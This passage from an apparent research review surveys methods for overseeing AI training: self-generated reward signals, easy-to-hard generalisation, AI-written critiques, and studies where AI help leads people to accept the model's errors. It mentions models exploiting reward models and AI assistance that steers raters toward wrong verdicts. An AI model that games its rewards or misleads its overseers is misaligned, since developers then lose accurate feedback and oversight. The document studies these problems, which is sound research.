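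*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) found that rewards from a model's own signals help on small datasets but stop working as training grows. *ConsistRM* (2026) warns that such rewards are easy to exploit because they are closely tied to the model being trained.

A reward model trained on self-made labels can still be harder to exploit than one trained on correct labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to find the first wrong step in a maths solution. Their score resembles mutual predictability because a language model rates the proposed errors in several solutions together. It too could be misleadingly high when every solution got the same label. Other models trained with this reward model exploited it less often and less severely than they exploited one trained on correct labels.

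### Learning from the easy comparisons

The other way to avoid weak labels is to train only on comparisons that people can judge well, which is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models trained this way sometimes learned the wrong rule. Other researchers have measured how well the approach works on questions with known answers.

On the podcast AXRP in 2024, the researcher Peter Hase described early tests in which training on easy questions was often 95 to 97% as effective as training on difficult ones. For college science questions, training on high-school questions worked as well as training on college ones, but third-grade questions worked noticeably worse. Results were also weaker for long chains of reasoning. Trivial questions, such as how many legs a dog has, produced about half the benefit. Hase thinks the model already has much of the knowledge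 it needs, and that it learns from the easy questions to answer truthfully and which subject it is dealing with.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated how difficult questions in six datasets are for language models, using published results from thousands of models and the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}},$$

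where $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ is a question's difficulty. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A model whose ability is 1 above the difficulty is right 73% of the time.

They then sorted each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. As the gap between levels grew, accuracy fell, sometimes below that of the model before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest questions quickly got worse on the harder half.

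The findings differ partly because different questions are difficult for people and for models. School grade and other human measures of difficulty had little relation to difficulty for models, so a set of questions that looks easy to people may include many that are hard for a model. This may have made the earlier results look better than they were. But a developer also has to divide comparisons by what people can judge, so Hase's tests are closer to the oversight problem in this respect. Neither set of tests included answers written to persuade.

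### When correctness is not what stands out

In an online discussion of ICM, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored follow-up work asked how well the method would work when a model knows what people want to hear and that differs from the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test this and two other difficulties in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are, because correctness is the most salient feature, true and false claims are about equally common, and every question has an answer.

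They tested prompting methods and *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They used the repeated labelling described above as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. For easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. The models, Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, had to answer without reasoning first.

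The first test used pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because those features are less salient to the model. The equivalent for the medical test would be a remark that a professor thinks the chance is 95%.

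Most methods had more trouble with features that occur naturally. When the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones. Repeated labelling was the exception. So a clear instruction was not enough to make most methods label the right feature.

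Unequal numbers of true and false claims in the training set had mixed effects. On maths problems, two kinds of unsupervised probe did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues had expected both imbalances to hurt performance. Comparisons largely avoid the imbalance, because each one provides one true claim and one false claim.

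Questions without an answer matter more for comparisons, since many pairs of answers are equally good or differ only in style. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. The researchers measured relative confidence as

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

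where $G$ stands for the scores on maths, $P$ for the scores on political opinions, and $\mu$ for an average. If maths scores are +2 or −2 and every opinion gets 0, the result is 100%. If the opinions also get +2 or −2, it is 50%.

Every method stayed below 60%, although some ranked a correct maths solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time. If the opinion scores and maths scores have the same average, a result below 60% means that the variance of the opinion scores is more than two thirds that of the maths scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, reports that repeated labelling eventually marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A reward model trained on such labels could learn a strong preference on questions where people disagree.

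### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. First, they trained a probe on unlabelled difficult questions and labelled easy ones at the same time. The unlabelled questions should help it find features that matter for the task, and the labelled ones should rule out features unrelated to correctness. Second, they combined up to 256 probes, hoping that some would track correctness even if the most salient feature was something else. They weighted each probe by either its agreement with the rest or its performance on the easy questions.

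Combining probes helped in some cases. One version distinguished accuracy from political leaning but did not solve the problem with explicit and toxic comments. Neither remedy worked reliably across the tests.

The tests did not include ICM itself or any method that retrains the whole model. The mixture of maths and politics was so artificial that some probes learned to tell the two subjects apart. Larger models that reason before answering might do better.

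But Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures only because they had reference labels. If a developer used the same methods on comparisons that nobody can check, the labels would be consistent and confident whether the model had found the better answers or only the ones a professor had endorsed. People would therefore still have to check what the model had learned. Wen and colleagues accept this. They suggest that people write the principles a model should follow, use ICM to label which answers follow them, and use scalable oversight to check that the model has interpreted the principles as intended.

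## Giving human judges help from AI

Someone still has to check what a model has learned from its own labels, and an AI assistant might help that person judge hard comparisons better. Such help often leads people to notice more flaws, but it can also lead them to repeat the assistant's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people who received a model's suggestions corrected its errors much less often than people who worked alone. This happened even with one kind of help that raised people's average accuracy.

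### Three kinds of help

A *critique* is a written list of problems in an answer. For the 95% answer about the medical test, a good critique would quote the faulty clause and explain the mistake, so the rater could check one clause instead of four paragraphs. But a critique can also describe a flaw that isn't there. An objection that the 2% answer "ignores how accurate the test is" would sound just as expert to a rater who can't do the arithmetic.

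A *candidate list* offers several possible verdicts, each with a short reason. For example, the rater might read that the short answer is better because it counts the people who test positive, and that the long one is better because it is more thorough. The list reminds the rater that more than one verdict is possible, but it also includes an argument for the wrong verdict, which a rater who already leans that way can accept.

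In *subtask delegation*, the model divides the judgement into smaller questions, such as how many people in 1,000 are ill, how many healthy people test positive, and which answer gives the right share. The model usually fills in the answers it is confident about and leaves the rest to the rater. A rater who couldn't judge the whole comparison may be able to judge each part, but the model's choice of questions can determine which answer the rater picks. If the model asked which answer explains false positives in more detail and which one recommends a second test, the rater could answer both questions correctly and still pick the 95% answer.

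### Early results with critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. They asked people to list as many problems as they could in a summary of one aspect of a text. Some people worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could copy and edit. The model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, some with a deliberate flaw that was meant to be hard to detect.

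The flaws were planted deliberately, so the person who planted each one could check whether someone else had found it. People found 27% of these flaws without help and 45% with help from the model's critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so the critiques did not noticeably lower the quality of what people reported.

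The researchers had first tried using critiques to help people compare answers. They took the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the reference label and tested whether critiques brought one person's judgement closer to it. Critiques written by people helped, but the model's critiques helped only slightly, and that improvement could have been chance, so the researchers dropped the experiment. The models of 2022 may have been too weak. The reference label was also unreliable for hard comparisons, because all five people could miss the same flaw.

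Critiques are useful only if they are easier to judge than the answer. Saunders and colleagues found no sign of this in people's agreement rates, which were about 75% both for comparing critiques and for comparing summaries.

A model may also recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. To measure this, the researchers chose between two summaries using either the model's own estimate of whether each had a flaw or a person's rating of how serious the model's critique was. Using the model's estimates led to better choices, and the difference did not shrink with larger models. On simple tasks such as addition, the critiques worked better.

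### Finding bugs and inventing them

Two years later, another OpenAI team tested critiques on a harder task, reviewing computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. To create the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from these rankings through standard RLHF.

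Knowing about a bug in advance made it easier for the contractors to tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded good. They agreed more often when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with errors ChatGPT had made itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software library involved.

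CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques for each piece of code and keeping the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + b \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 2.0, while another has five comments and a score of 1.1. The shorter one wins by 2.2 to 1.6 when $b = 0.1$, but the longer one wins by 3.1 to 2.8 when $b = 0.4$. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of RLHF.

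The contractors also worked with CriticGPT, starting from its comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to. These teams found more of the serious problems than people alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT, though, so the people helped mainly by removing false claims.

The researchers also tried CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference probably overstates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The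 researchers also had no reference labels to show how many of these problems were real.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on labels from people helped by AI critics. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but warned that the critics might replace some human biases with new ones.

### Checking an answer can increase trust in it

In ordinary use, people often know the model's answer before they start checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this situation with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language also used in FindTheFlaws.

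The participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct, and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. After twenty minutes of research, people were therefore about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

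The research even increased people's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many participants took finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI was correct. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

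Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. On MMLU questions, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people probably ask more about difficult questions.

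A rough calculation shows that the explanation is plausible. Unaided participants scored 57.2% on questions with four options. If they knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the others, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 0.43.$$

People scored 75.4% with the chatbot. They could have reached that score by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest, if it was right on 57% of those. Its overall accuracy was 66%, so this is easily possible without anyone detecting a mistake in its answers. On QuALITY, participants had no time to read the stories and could rarely have known the answers, so this strategy does not explain the improvement there.

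This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it provides no oversight of questions that only the model can answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any oversight method with a simple alternative, in which people just read the answer the model would normally give.

### People and models make different mistakes

If people and a model fail on different questions, combining them could produce better verdicts than either source alone. Researchers call this *human-AI complementarity*. Shi and colleagues looked for it in 3,957 items from eight datasets, with 416 raters. Three people judged each item without help, three with a candidate list and three with subtasks, for a total of 35,613 judgements. In each condition, the most common of the three answers counted as the human verdict.

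The researchers judged more than 40 datasets against five conditions. The task had to resemble real oversight work, such as monitoring an AI agent. At least 90% of the reference labels had to be correct, backed by experts or a carefully checked answer key. A test model had to score below 70%, so that people had errors to correct. The task also had to reflect current or near-future uses of AI, and the dataset's licence had to allow the research. Many datasets failed because models had nearly solved them. On one test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, the model scored 95.8%.

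The table gives accuracy on the 3,163 items set aside for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate lists, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the subtasks.

| What the judge decides | People alone | With candidate list | With subtasks | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbot replies a user preferred | 46% | 50% | 45% | 53% |
| Whether statements about a culture are true | 71% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
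| Whether a household robot should do a task | 85% | 83% | 84% | 78% |
| Whether an AI model's message is deceptive | 47% | 42% | 48% | 47% |
| Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | 61% | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| Factual questions that call for a web search | 80% | 53% | 77% | 81% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 42% | 48% | 49% |
| Questions about when to treat groups differently | 38% | 69% | 72% | 84% |

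The dataset in the first row is closest to the comparisons used in RLHF, and nobody did much better than chance on it. The reference label was the choice of the person who had the conversation, but the raters did not see the earlier messages. Some of their "errors" may have been differences in taste or reasonable judgements based on less information, so the other datasets are better evidence about whether help corrects mistakes.

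Across all 3,957 items, people working alone were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Their mistakes overlapped only partly.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Someone who always knew which source to trust would be right whenever at least one source was, or 78.0% of the time (65.3% + 12.7%). On the test items, this ceiling was higher for people paired with either model (78 to 79%) than for Sonnet paired with Gemini (75%). People can therefore be worth consulting even if a second model is more accurate than they are, because their mistakes are less like the first model's.

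### Help made people miss more of the model's errors

Shi and colleagues then compared people with and without help, looking separately at items the assisting model answered correctly and items it answered wrongly.

| Human accuracy | Candidate list from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% alone, 61.7% with help | 62.5% alone, 64.5% with help |
| Items the model got right | 7.3 points higher with help | 11.5 points higher with help |
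| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% alone, 20.6% with help | 36.2% alone, 21.8% with help |

Gemini was wrong on about 1,450 items, and with subtasks the number of these that people got right fell from about 520 to about 320. The highest accuracy that people and Gemini could reach together fell from 76.6% to about 71%. These losses don't appear in the first row, where subtasks look mildly useful.

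The candidate lists often included the right answer, but people didn't choose it. The researchers had shuffled the candidates and hidden the model's confidence to discourage people from following its top candidate. Even so, when the top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the chatbot replies.

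Subtasks often left raters with little to do. On the culture questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Raters mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing knowledge it lacked.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On the robot tasks, only 11 people worked without help, compared with 43 who received subtasks. The two kinds of help also came from different models, so the results can't show which kind is better. Still, accuracy on the model's errors fell with both kinds of help, and also when the researchers scored raters individually. Differences between the groups would have to be large to explain all of these drops.

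The researchers also found two errors in their data that would have distorted the results. Some early questions had about seven unassisted answers each but only three assisted ones, which made the unassisted majority look more accurate. On the culture questions, the software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers from people with subtasks. This imbalance had produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. Experiments with other kinds of help could easily have the same problems.

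### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model chooses the better answer in 80 of 100 comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons people get right with and without the model's help.

| | Model right (80) | Model wrong (20) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| People with help | 74 | 5 | 79 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Average accuracy rises by 11 points, but people now correct only 5 of the model's 20 errors, down from 12. They would be slightly more accurate if they copied every one of the model's verdicts. If their choices are used to train a reward model, the data will include 15 of the model's mistakes that people endorsed, up from 8.

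An experiment should therefore report accuracy separately for the items the model gets right and those it gets wrong. This requires a large dataset. Measuring accuracy on the model's errors to within about 7 percentage points takes roughly 200 errors, which means 1,000 comparisons if the model is right 80% of the time and 4,000 if it is right 95% of the time. Experimenters could deliberately include more of the model's mistakes, but participants might notice and trust the model less than they would in practice. Recchia and colleagues similarly point out that consultancy experiments in which the model defends a wrong answer half the time can't show how people treat a model they know is usually right.

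### Choosing between the person and the model

Another approach is to collect verdicts from both the person and the model and have a program choose between them. For example, it might accept the model's verdict unless the person is more confident. Shi and colleagues tried several such rules in 260 combinations of dataset, kind of help and measure of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the more accurate single source.

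The rules failed largely because confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 73% of the time. A rule based on confidence also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 items that people got right, so a rule based on the consistency of its answers never used the human verdict on those items.

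Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had earlier found a similar obstacle in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Using the model's confidence to choose between its answer and a person's raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to only 69.3%. They also gave people the model's two most likely answers on items where its confidence was low. Human accuracy on those items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions, not because they got much better at rejecting wrong ones.

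Other tasks have produced better results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI answers. Using the AI's confidence to decide whether to take the human's rating or the AI's worked better than using either alone. People relied too much on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In the medical test example, this would mean giving the rater the number of sick and healthy people who test positive, without any opinion about which answer is better.

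*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people can also benefit from an assistant that makes recommendations. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People reviewed these cases against a list of requirements. Without help, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but with its recommendations they were more accurate than it on most. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. Clear requirements may have made the AI's mistakes easier to find than they are in an open-ended comparison.

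### What splitting a task can't do

Subtasks could in principle turn one hard judgement into several easy ones, as those legal requirements do. But when a model divides up a question, raters can still reach wrong answers, even if the question has a definite answer. One item in the study by Shi and colleagues asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer. Three raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Gemini's final answer, which the raters never saw, was correct.

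Another item asked which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. All three people who worked alone chose the reply the user preferred. Gemini's subtasks included a question about which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy, and Gemini had already filled in the other reply as the answer. All three people who were given the subtasks chose that other reply. The researchers selected these items because help had a large effect on them, so the items show how subtasks can mislead people but not how often this happens.

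Splitting a question into subtasks can also produce subtasks that don't address the original question. According to Shi and colleagues, subtasks in the study by Xu and colleagues helped people with factual questions and reading comprehension, but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks for detecting deception were about the topic of a conversation instead of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues therefore had the model explain how each subtask related to the overall goal.

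Better subtasks might fix these problems, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper one. It considers AI agents that do safety research, and people who have to decide whether that research shows that a new model is safe. Methods that split up a task usually assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but some parts will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to a more capable one. Splitting that question further may not help, because someone still has to decide which differences between the two models matter.

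Bowkis and colleagues do not rule out splitting, which helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Nobody yet knows how often that is true of safety research. The medical test is an especially favourable case because every part has a right answer and the last step is dividing one number by another.

Putting the parts back together can be just as hard. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then reads ten research papers, each of which alone would move the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of safety. If the papers are independent, the combined odds are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and add no other evidence, the odds are only 3 to 1. A reader could therefore judge every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion by treating the papers as independent.

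This argument is theoretical, but researchers can test it with a form of sandwiching. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts problems whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways and measuring whether new oversight methods help them more than existing ones.
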